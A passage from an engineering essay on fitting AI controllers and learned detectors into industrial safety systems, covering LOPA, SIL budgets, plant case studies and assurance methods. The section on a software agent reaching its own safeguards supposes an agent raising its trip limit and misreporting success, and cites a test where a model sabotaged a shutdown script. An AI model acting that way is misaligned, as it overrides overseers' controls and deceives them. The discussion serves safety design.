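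These results come from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. They are also better evidence of savings than of safety. By the formula used earlier for testing, four years without a dangerous failure show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3/4, or 0.75, per year. Showing a rate below 0.1 per year, the figure in the LOPA for V-1, would take 30 years without a dangerous failure on one column. Companies accept that figure for ordinary loops because they have decades of experience with huge numbers of them, but they have nothing comparable for learned controllers. The record also covers more than one version of the model, since a new one started in April 2022.

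That last detail comes from an interview with the plant's staff in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. They say they weren't worried, because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could always return to normal control. But during the 35 days, operators phoned one of them several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not expected. An operator can't easily tell whether an odd move is effective or dangerous, but a trip doesn't depend on that judgment because it responds only to the measurement.

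Returning these two valves to normal control means adjusting them by hand, and operators will get less practice at that each year the AI runs.

### Newer industrial cases

Yokogawa (2025) describes a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated AI agents control a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with chemicals called amines. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. Initial results include 10% to 15% less amine and steam use and about 5% less electricity use, but a detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa announced the project.

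Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept at Borouge International's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi, in which Honeywell's AI agents act for the operator to resolve abnormal situations. They take over part of the response when something goes wrong, whereas the AI at Yokkaichi took over a routine task.

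Putting an AI agent in the basic process control system (BPCS) can affect a layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Many plants claim a risk reduction factor of ten for an operator's response to an alarm. If the agent takes over that response, it replaces the human layer with another BPCS layer, which counts toward the limit of one or two such layers per event. A plant that left the old factor in its worksheet might be counting protection that no longer exists.

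*Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) presents a design for AI-controlled robots that the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS developed for Hitachi. A simulated robot arm had to carry a workpiece to a target without hitting a worker who entered its space in various ways. Reinforcement learning produced the function that plans the arm's path, but does not guarantee that the path is safe. The researchers therefore surrounded the function with an "AI Safety Envelope" of measures for self-protection, self-monitoring and self-checking.

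The researchers ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and recorded how often the arm finished safely and how often it completed its task. Each measure improved safety, and combining them all worked better than using any one alone. But the envelope sometimes intervened when the AI would have finished safely without it, which is equivalent to a spurious trip. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but gives no percentages. The simulated worker could also behave only in ways the researchers had programmed.

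The Hitachi design is also more ambitious than the process model, because its envelope is supposed to turn an unreliable AI function into a reliable subsystem. Someone therefore has to show how reliable the combination is. At Yokkaichi, nobody has to show this for the AI and its rules, because other systems protect the plant.

### What CISA and its partners advise

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the US, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI in the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance supports most of the view that AI should be treated as part of the basic process control system (BPCS).

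The agencies' guidance states that AI such as large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. This clearly rules out a chatbot that decides when to close ESDV-1, but the phrase "such as" makes it less clear whether a neural network with three inputs is also ruled out. The agencies' broad description of AI techniques includes ladder logic and some safety instrumented systems, though the guidance concentrates on machine learning, LLMs and AI agents.

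The agencies recommend limiting AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Yokkaichi gives AI more control than this advice favors, because its operators normally only monitor, but it follows the advice to test in stages and keep a way back to conventional or manual control. The agencies also want plants to set thresholds for switching back, and they warn that operators can lose the skills they need when that happens.

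CISA also prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent inbound access. This suits an AI that predicts maintenance needs. But an AI that moves valves has to send commands back, so a plant that follows the advice would probably have to run it inside the control network.

The agencies say software safety thresholds can shift from fixed set points to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. This suggestion fits the process model less well. An anomaly detector would be a poor replacement for PSHH-1's limit of 3.75 bar, which engineers can check across the whole range with 100 tests. It can still be useful in the BPCS, and it may well catch faults that a fixed limit would miss.

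### What the model needs

The arrangement works on V-1 because the vessel meets five conditions.

| Condition | How V-1 meets it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard shows in a measurable variable | PT-2 measures the pressure | The trip has nothing to compare with a limit |
| Engineers know a safe state | ESDV-1 closed | Stopping may itself cause harm |
| The trip has enough time | ESDV-1 closes before the pressure reaches 4 bar | The trip works but acts too late |
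| The AI cannot write to the trip | PSHH-1 has its own logic solver and workstation | The AI can change or disable its own limit |
| Something bounds the demand rate | About one demand in ten years | Accidents become more frequent with the trip unchanged |

An AI can undermine the first condition by creating a different hazard. If an optimiser on V-1 switched to a cheaper feed that slowly corroded the steel, the vessel could rupture at 3 bar, and PSHH-1 would never act. The hazard analysis therefore has to cover what else the AI can change besides the variable the trip measures.

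The safe state also needs careful thought, because stopping a physical action midway can create new risks (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026, *Physical AI Safety*). Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random moments and comparing what it does with an approved plan. A plant could similarly test an AI controller by switching it off at random points in a simulator and checking that PIC-1 can take over from each one.

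The trip's response time is easy to overlook when an AI is added to the control layer, because the trip itself hasn't changed. Suppose ESDV-1 takes 4 seconds to close after the pressure passes 3.75 bar. If the pressure can rise by at most 0.05 bar per second, it reaches no more than 3.95 bar, and the relief valve stays shut. An AI that moved two valves together might make the pressure rise by 0.1 bar per second. It would then reach 4.15 bar, and the vessel would depend on the relief valve even though the trip had worked correctly. The Yokkaichi staff cite as an advantage that their AI can operate two valves at once, which a human can't. To use this advantage, a plant has to recalculate the response time or limit how fast the valves may move.

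### The demand rate

The set point optimiser in the earlier example raised demands on PSHH-1 from 0.1 to 0.5 per year. If it ran V-1 closer still to the limit and raised demands to 1 per year, the same multiplication would give 0.0001 accidents per year, ten times the company's target. To meet the target, PSHH-1 would need a risk reduction factor of 1,000. ESDV-1 alone has a PFD of 0.006, which limits the factor to less than 170, so the company would have to buy a second shut-off valve.

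The multiplication is slightly pessimistic. A hidden fault in the trip lasts only until the next proof test or the next demand, whichever comes first, and frequent demands reveal faults sooner. If hidden faults arise at a rate λ, demands arrive at a rate D, and technicians test every T years, then demands find the trip dead at a rate of about

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)].

A PFD of 0.01 with a yearly test corresponds to a failure rate of λ = 0.02 per year. In the table, both results are multiplied by the relief valve's PFD of 0.01.

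| Demands per year | Accidents per year, simple product | Accidents per year, full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.97 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.74 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.18 × 10⁻³ |

The full formula levels off as demands become frequent, but at one demand a year the increase is still more than sevenfold.

A tenfold increase in demands does not take a reckless optimiser. If the pressure fluctuates around its set point in a bell-shaped pattern with standard deviation σ, it crosses a limit that lies a margin m above the set point about

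N₀ × e^(−m²/2σ²)

times a year, where N₀ is the number of times it rises through the set point itself. Take σ as 0.05 bar and N₀ as once a minute, or 525,600 a year.

| Set point | Margin to the trip | Demands per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.45 bar | 0.30 bar | 0.008 |
| 3.50 bar | 0.25 bar | 2 |
| 3.55 bar | 0.20 bar | 180 |

Raising the set point from 3.45 to 3.50 bar makes demands on the trip about 245 times as frequent if disturbances follow a bell curve. Real disturbances don't follow one exactly, so the precise figure means little, but a small change in set point can still increase demands steeply. A plant therefore needs a fixed limit on the set point that the AI cannot change.

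However, a good AI reduces the fluctuations. With σ at 0.04 bar, a set point of 3.50 bar causes only about 0.002 demands a year, so the steadier controller could run at higher pressure and still be safer. It may not stay safer if the owner rewards it for output, because an optimiser rewarded this way will tend to use the extra steadiness to raise the set point until it meets a limit.

Counting trips is a slow way to measure the demand rate, because even at one demand a year, the first may not come for a year or more. Pressure exceeds an alarm level such as 3.5 bar more often, so counting those excursions gives an earlier warning. The announcements from Yokkaichi and Fadhili report steam, quality and workload, but not how often the process came close to a trip, which would be the most useful number for judging safety.

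### A robot that falls when its power is cut

A two-legged robot has no equivalent of closing the shutdown valve ESDV-1. Cutting the power brings an ordinary factory arm to a harmless stop, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over, possibly onto someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". The robot's safe state is standing still, but it can reach and hold that state only if its balancing software keeps working, so it does not meet the second condition in the form that a trip needs.

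Siemens researchers built a conventional safety chain around a small humanoid that carried cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre space. A light curtain detects anyone who enters, and a safety PLC sends a stop command by radio. In a comparable Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, two power switches called contactors then cut the supply, and this part has a dangerous failure rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The robot relies on balancing software instead of contactors, and nobody has established a failure rate for that software.

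The team interrupted communications in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand within 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but twelve successes only rule out a failure probability above about 22%, at 95% confidence. Stopping is also slow, taking up to about 1.1 seconds after a stop command, most of which is the time the robot itself takes to halt. At the relevant standard's assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the length of the workspace's shorter side. Stopping the robot more abruptly could make it fall, especially in the middle of a step.

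Ding and colleagues suggest limiting the robot's walking speed and how often it has to stop, and adding physical protection against falls. They also discuss a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before that becomes impossible. This resembles the decision logic in a simplex architecture, but the monitor's prediction is probabilistic, so it can't guarantee a safe stop. A simpler way for a factory to make cutting the power safe again would be to keep people beyond the distance the robot can fall, or to hold the robot on an overhead tether. Either would take away some of the freedom that makes a humanoid attractive.

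### A software agent that can reach its own safeguards

Suppose a plant gives an AI agent access to its engineering workstation so that it can tune control loops and correct faults. If the same workstation can program the safety PLC, the agent can also change PSHH-1's limit. Even without a hostile purpose, an agent instructed to reduce spurious trips might raise the limit from 3.75 to 3.95 bar and report that it had succeeded. The fourth condition would then have failed, and the calculations for V-1 would no longer be valid.

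AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model tasks on a computer and warned it that a script would shut the computer down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the script, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The set-up was artificial and the model is now old, but the result shows why a safeguard should not be a file that the agent can edit.

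In a chemical plant, defenders of the model could reasonably propose giving the AI agent no account on the safety workstation, removing the key from the safety PLC, and putting a hardwired switch or relief valve behind both. The Triton attackers got past weaker versions of such barriers, so an agent with similar hacking skills might do so too, although it could not reprogram a relief valve. CISA adds that logs should give the AI its own identity so that investigators can separate its actions from those of people and ordinary machines.

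The answer is weaker for an agent that works only with software, such as one that manages a company's servers. Often no single measurement shows harm, so the first condition fails as well. Defenders propose running the agent in a closed environment, passing its commands through a separate gateway that accepts only a short list, and asking a person to approve any change to the safeguards. A physical switch can still cut the agent's power or network connection. Unlike PSHH-1, the switch has no pressure reading to trigger it, and cutting the connection does not undo what the agent has already sent elsewhere.

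### Nuclear warning and launch

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signaled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had probably triggered it. An automatic launch at that signal could have started a nuclear war. But a system that always blocked a launch would not be safe by default either, because a country that cannot retaliate may invite an attack.

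Again there is no known safe state, and this time no change to the design of the stop can provide one. Other conditions are also doubtful. Sensors detect heat or radar echoes, from which people have to infer an attack, and a land-based missile takes only about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States.

Defenders of the process model can keep part of it by treating two cases separately. For an accidental or unauthorised launch, not launching is clearly the safe state, so coded locks that keep a weapon inert until it receives the right signal work much like a de-energize-to-trip valve. For a response to an apparent attack, defenders of the model would keep AI out of the launch path and use it at most to advise people, who would compare its assessment with data from independent satellites and radars.

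They would also try to make waiting less dangerous. A country whose missile submarines can survive a first strike does not have to decide within minutes, so holding back is closer to a safe state. When an analysis calls for SIL 4, IEC 61511 likewise advises changing the process before relying more heavily on the trip.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement keeps an AI from launching weapons by itself, but the decision still has no safe state. A leader who has ten minutes to decide and relies mainly on an AI's assessment may do little more than pass on its answer.

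## AI inside the safety function

A conventional trip needs a variable that an instrument can measure, such as the pressure in V-1, and some hazards have no such variable. If a flange near the vessel leaks flammable gas, PT-2 may still read a normal 3 bar. Fixed gas detectors respond only when gas reaches them, so the wind can carry a leak past them all. An infrared camera can cover the whole area, but something has to decide whether a faint smudge in the image is gas, steam or a shadow, and engineers cannot express that decision as a limit like 3.75 bar. Detecting a person walking through a large open work area poses a similar problem.

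Supporters of learned components argue that, for such hazards, a trained network should be able to earn safety credit, meaning a risk reduction factor that the plant may use in its LOPA. If only a network can recognise the hazard, refusing the network credit does not produce a better trip. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, accepts part of this argument. Where AI detects serious threats that nothing could detect before, the benefit may well outweigh an occasional wrong decision. The guidance is more cautious about high-consequence uses, and it questions whether anyone could trust AI enough to replace a conventional safety system, which a camera that looks for gas plumes would not do.

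The plant could already use the camera as an alarm, or as a BPCS layer with a risk reduction factor of up to 10. Suppose it needs a factor of 20 from the function "close ESDV-1 when the camera detects gas". That function would be SIL 1, so the network has to go inside the SIS.

### A case built in stages

The technique tables in IEC 61508-3 fit a trained network badly, so supporters propose an assurance case instead. This is a written argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) compares it to arguing in court. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method for building such a case. The right-hand column applies the stages to the plume camera.

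| Stage | What the developers have to argue |
|---|---|
| Safety scoping | The camera must detect a leak of a given size within a given time |
| Safety requirements | The network may miss only a certain share of images or leaks |
| Data management | The images are relevant, correctly labelled, balanced and complete |
| Model learning | The chosen network suits the task and passes the developers' own tests |
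| Model verification | It also passes tests that a separate team designed |
| Model deployment | It still works with the real camera, processor and valve |

If the evidence fails at one stage, the developers go back to an earlier one.

AMLAS assumes that the network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to programs that learn by trial and error. These programs produce their own data as they act, so the data stage yields three plans instead of data sets: one for training, one for the developers' tests, and one, which the developers do not see, for independent verification.

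Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it succeeded 60.2% of the time, averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in 7.6% of missions. It also met all three requirements in 500 random trials run by the verification team. The team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. Its success rate fell to 57.6% and its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so it failed two of the three requirements.

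The independent tests exposed a weakness that the developers' average had hidden, which is a good argument for the method. But an assessor would still have to catch two problems. The requirement limits each mission to 20 steps, but the teams compared that limit with an average, and many missions can exceed 20 steps when the average is 15.9. The success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it does not show that the true rate is at least 60%. AMLAS organises the evidence but does not specify how much is enough for SIL 1.

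### From a safety target to a miss rate

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives the network's requirements from a safety target. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them.

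If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the system fails with probability

P = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.1 the result is 0.00005, a quarter of the permitted figure, and at p = 0.124 it just meets the target. A network that misses one image in ten therefore looks good enough. Pai also calculates that checking the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points takes about 26,400 independent images.

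But successive video images are not independent. Pai acknowledges this and uses the formula only to set requirements, not to verify that a network meets them. A network that misses every image of one sign in ten, and no other images, meets the 10% requirement for images but misses 10% of signs, 500 times the target of 0.02%. Pai keeps the target for the whole sequence as a separate requirement. By the 4.6/p rule for 99% confidence, testing that target directly would take about 23,000 approaches to a sign without a miss.

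### A camera that is 99% accurate

Suppose a supplier advertises the plume camera as 99% accurate per image. The plant first has to ask which images that figure covers. If only 1% of them show gas, a program that always outputs "no gas" is also 99% accurate, but its PFD is 1 because it misses every leak.

Finding gas in 99% of the images that contain it would not give the network a PFD of 0.01. With Pai's rule of six images out of 12 and independent errors, the PFD would be about 8 × 10⁻¹², or one missed leak in 130 billion. That figure is not credible, because images of the same leak share the same weather, background and viewing angle, which makes the network's errors strongly correlated.

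If a test has 100 staged leaks with 120 images of each, and the network misses 120 of the 12,000 images, the result depends on how those misses are distributed among the leaks.

| Where the 120 missed images fall | Leaks missed in the test | PFD in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| One or two in each leak | 0 of 100 | Below 0.03, with 95% confidence |
| All in one leak | 1 of 100 | About 0.01, if the staged leaks are typical |
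| All in one leak, the only one behind steam | 1 of 100 | About 0.2, if steam hides a fifth of real leaks |

The first two rows also depend on the staged leaks having the same mix of conditions as real ones. In the last row, the network misses every leak behind steam and the function does not even reach SIL 1, although the accuracy per image is 99% in all three rows.

Ladkin describes a fatal case in which errors persisted from image to image. In 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle in Arizona hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. The system had sensed her, but its classification of her kept changing and resetting during the last five seconds before impact.

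Staged leaks can also contain clues that real ones lack. IET repeats an anecdote about a program that was meant to recognise fish in images but learned to look for the fingers holding them. A plume network might similarly learn to recognise the test rig's hose instead of the plume.

### What would support SIL 1

Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certifier TÜV Rheinland, ask in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) whether AI needs a safety integrity level (SIL) at all. They answer that the hazard determines the SIL, whatever is inside the controller.

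They think the assessment has to change. Machine learning is a form of statistics, like fitting a line to points, so a trained model has an error probability even when its code is perfect. They count that probability toward the limit on random failures, whereas a conventional PFD calculation leaves software out. Pai also gives the network a failure probability, but on the grounds that the randomness comes from the inputs, as Butler and Finelli argued for ordinary programs.

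Braband and Schäbe split a SIL 1 limit of 0.1 equally between hardware and algorithm. Half of the algorithm's 0.05 covers its estimated error rate, and the other half covers the chance that a limited training sample has made the estimate too optimistic. Their example sorts objects into two groups by a single number, and they assume the shape of its distribution is known. They challenge other engineers to make a safety argument for a classifier that sorts points on a plane when nobody knows the underlying rule. They conclude that if this is impossible, at least some kinds of AI cannot be used in safety functions.

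A similar budget works for the plume camera. A risk reduction factor of 20 allows a PFD of 0.05. ESDV-1 uses 0.006 of that, and 0.014 is a reasonable allowance for the camera, processor and logic solver. That leaves 0.03 for the network, so it may miss up to 3% of leaks. The table shows how many independent, representative leaks would demonstrate this with 99% confidence.

| Leaks missed in the test | Leaks needed |
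|---|---|
| 0 | 150 |
| 1 | 220 |
| 2 | 280 |

A cautious tester repairs any fault found in a conventional program and starts the test again, but a trained network will nearly always miss something, so the test plan has to allow for misses. The team must also choose in advance how many leaks to test, because otherwise it could keep testing until the results looked good.

A supplier could realistically stage 150 leaks, which is the best argument for allowing SIL 1 credit. Making those leaks representative would be difficult, because operators of a plant with few leaks do not know how often they occur at night, in rain or behind steam. The team could avoid this problem by testing each condition separately. Testing ten conditions with 150 leaks each would take 1,500 leaks, and the result would hold for any mixture of those ten but would not cover any other condition.

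Hours in service are a poor substitute for tests with staged leaks. Braband and Schäbe cite a requirement of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1, which would take one device about 340 years. A hundred cameras could accumulate those hours in under four years, but nearly all of them would pass without a leak. The record would therefore show that the cameras seldom raise false alarms, but it would provide almost no evidence of how often they miss gas.

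Critics doubt that tests alone can show an AI component is safe enough. The IET considers tests unlikely to demonstrate even the least demanding failure rates in the standards, and asks for analytical evidence as well. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind of analytical evidence, a proof that a network's answer cannot change if the image changes by less than a certain amount. Such a proof helps against camera noise and subtle tampering, but not against steam in front of a leak, which changes the image far more.

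Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, also write that railways do not currently use AI in safety-critical functions, and that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, well short of what SILs require. The comparison is rough because accuracy is the share of images a model gets right, while railway SILs are defined by failure rates per hour. A SIL 1 trip in demand mode is allowed to miss up to one demand in ten, so the process industry could be an easier place to start using AI in safety functions.

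Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid a full assessment. One is to use AI only where its errors cannot cause serious harm. The other is to have a simple conventional system, with the required SIL, check every dangerous decision. The second way suits an AI controller backed up by a trip, but no simple system can check whether the camera has overlooked a plume.

### When the right answer is unclear

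Ladkin's main objection to TR 5469 is to the architecture it assumes for AI. TR 5469 describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses it, and suggests that existing standards can often cover the algorithm. This description does not fit adaptive control, such as the system NASA flew on a modified F-15, in which a neural network helped to determine the commands to the control surfaces. The network is part of the controller, so there is no ordinary algorithm to separate from it. The plume camera fits the description better, because one part classifies images and a conventional program counts to six and closes the valve.

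Ladkin also distinguishes precise domains from vague ones, which matters more for the camera. A domain is precise if its questions, such as whether the pressure is above 3.75 bar, have definite answers, and vague if they do not. Doctors may disagree about whether a scan is normal, and engineers about whether a wisp at the edge of a picture is a leak. A model can still be accurate in a vague domain, but people have to judge its accuracy from experience and expert opinion.

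If the experts who label the images disagree about 5% of them, comparing the function's results with their labels cannot establish a miss rate of 3%. Staged leaks solve part of the problem, since the team knows when it opened the valve and how much gas escaped. The plant still has to decide how small a leak the function may ignore.

Ladkin would also ask whether a model is traceable, meaning it can give a chain of reasoning for its answer. If other software queries the model, its accuracy matters only on the queries it will receive. This helps the case for the camera, because the network only has to recognise gas in one camera's view. Ladkin calls turning these properties into risk figures the big question, and does not attempt it.

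### A verified monitor beside the network

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, accept that engineers cannot fully verify a large network, so they verify a small program beside it instead. In their framework, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), engineers write a safety rule in a formal language for signals that change over time. A tool turns the rule into a monitor, which checks the network's behaviour against the rule and triggers a fallback if the behaviour violates it.

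FAME was tested on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The rule required any pedestrian within 30 metres to remain detected, with a confidence score above 0.8, in at least 90% of images. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In 100 harder ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times without any outward sign, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, low sun hid a pedestrian for 12 images, and the monitor detected the failure because a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared.

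In the two cases it missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang treat this as a gap in the rule and propose a new rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". A simulator's data identify the true pedestrians, but a monitor in a real car would need another sensor to apply the rule. A monitor that relies on the detector's output also cannot detect a person the detector never found. It depends on the detector much as PIC-1's alarm depends on PIC-1's transmitter.

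For the same reason, the plant could not multiply probabilities as Littlewood and Rushby do for a complex channel and a simple one. Even if the monitor's code is perfect, the monitor still fails on cases its rule leaves out. Its measured performance is also uncertain, because with 29 catches out of 31, the true miss rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence, and the scenarios came from a simulator.

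Showing that false alarms are rare enough takes even more evidence. Yang and Wang calculate that zero false alarms in 100 runs is still compatible with a rate of 3.6% per run. A plume camera that decides every ten seconds makes about 3.15 million decisions a year, so one false alarm per million decisions would shut the plant down about three times a year.

A monitor could still help by checking whether the camera's view is clear. For example, the plant could mount a warm plate in view of the camera, and a simple program could treat the camera as failed whenever steam or dirt hid the plate. That would turn some hidden failures into detected ones, though a leak elsewhere in the picture might still be hidden.

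Myklebust and colleagues show a fuller arrangement, adapted from TR 5469, in which a supervisor can switch from the AI to a simple backup that brings the process to a safe state. Flehmig's extension adds separate components for monitoring and updating the AI and puts a human supervisor over both. A person can reasonably take several days to decide whether to update a network, but cannot approve every trip within seconds.

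In her part of the presentation, Lundteigen foresees AI inside a SIF only "in rare cases". She expects more from AI assistants that help classify equipment failures or find conflicting assumptions in hazard analyses. For the rare cases, she adds phases to the IEC 61511 life cycle, from preparing data and training the network to monitoring it in service, and notes that existing functional safety standards do not cover these phases.

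### Drift and retraining

The 150 staged leaks are evidence about one network under certain conditions. Engineers call a written description of such conditions an operational design domain. For the plume camera, it might specify the distance, light, weather and amount of steam. The conditions can change while the network stays the same. IET mentions seasonal changes and degrading sensors, and a new camera with a different resolution can also change the conditions.

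Suppose the network misses 2% of leaks in clear air and 40% behind steam. If steam hides 2% of leaks, the network's PFD is

0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.40 ≈ 0.028,

which is within its budget of 0.03. The plant then installs a steam vent nearby, and the share of leaks behind steam rises to 15%. The PFD becomes

0.85 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.077.

With 0.02 for the hardware, the risk reduction factor falls from about 21 to about 10. Real leaks are too rare to reveal this drop, so the plant has to monitor the images, for example their contrast or how often steam crosses the view. It may also be able to move the vent or the camera without changing the network.

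If the plant retrains the network instead, it has modified a safety function. When a programmer changes one rung of ladder logic, an impact analysis can often show that the other rungs are unaffected. Retraining can change every parameter, so a network that gets better at finding plumes behind steam may get worse at finding thin plumes at night. Ladkin cites research showing that some networks make different decisions when trained on the same data in a different order. Repeating the original training might therefore produce a different program.

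The IET calls for an impact assessment, followed by new verification and validation, before a changed network returns to service. This requirement, like TR 5469, rules out learning in service. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe change management after drift as costly and slow, and hope that standard methods will shorten it.

The team can usually reuse the hazard analysis, the requirements and the test rig for the new network, but it has to restart the count of successful tests. It can replay its recordings of the 150 leaks as tests only if nobody has used them to train or choose the new version. Once the developers have studied the missed leaks and trained on them, a perfect score on the same recordings is weak evidence that the network will detect other leaks, and the team has to stage new leaks.

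### Conventional code that AI writes or proves

AI can also help develop a safety function that contains no AI. A language model might write PSHH-1's ladder logic or prove a property of the software in its safety PLC. The finished program still compares a pressure with a limit. It does not drift, and engineers can review and test it by the usual methods.

Proof used to take too much effort for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years for the seL4 operating system kernel and about three for the CompCert compiler. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account of AI assistance, an expert found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". Anthropic's later *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude produced a complete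 computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied this ability to ordinary software. Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

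For safety PLCs, the main effect is to make proofs about software less expensive. Until now few manufacturers could have afforded to prove much about a PLC's embedded software, but they may soon be able to. Any proof of PSHH-1's logic depends on that software. Claude's reliability matters little here, because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. If Claude writes a wrong proof, the checker rejects it and the error only wastes time, whereas a wrong answer from the plume camera can leave a leak undetected.

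The checker also simplifies tool qualification, which means showing that a development tool will not introduce or conceal a fault. IEC 61508 distinguishes tools that can put faults into the running code, such as compilers, from tools that can only fail to reveal them, such as test programs. The IET recommends qualifying tools under conventional standards wherever possible. That would be very hard for a large language model, especially one that its supplier keeps updating. A manufacturer can more easily qualify the checker and treat the model's output as untrusted until it passes the check.

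TR 5469 does not clearly give credit for this approach. It lists no suitable methods for class III software that helps to develop an automatic safety function, even if a separate tool checks the result. The approach also relies on a tool that translates the source code into the checker's language and a compiler that turns the source code into machine code, so both need evidence that they can be trusted.

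The proofs also cover only the stated properties, so a program can be free of memory errors and still contain the wrong pressure limit. A result for single-threaded programs does not apply to a PLC that runs several tasks at once. If a library is repaired, the manufacturer has to assess the new version before using it.

Making proofs easier to produce does not prevent mistakes in the specification, and AI could add to them if it writes the specification too. Lundteigen suggests using AI to convert safety requirements into machine-readable data, and Yang and Wang suggest that language models could draft formal rules for engineers to refine. If a model copied the limit wrongly, the code could be proved to match the wrong limit. An engineer who knows V-1 therefore still has to read the formal requirement and check the limit, the sensor and the valve.
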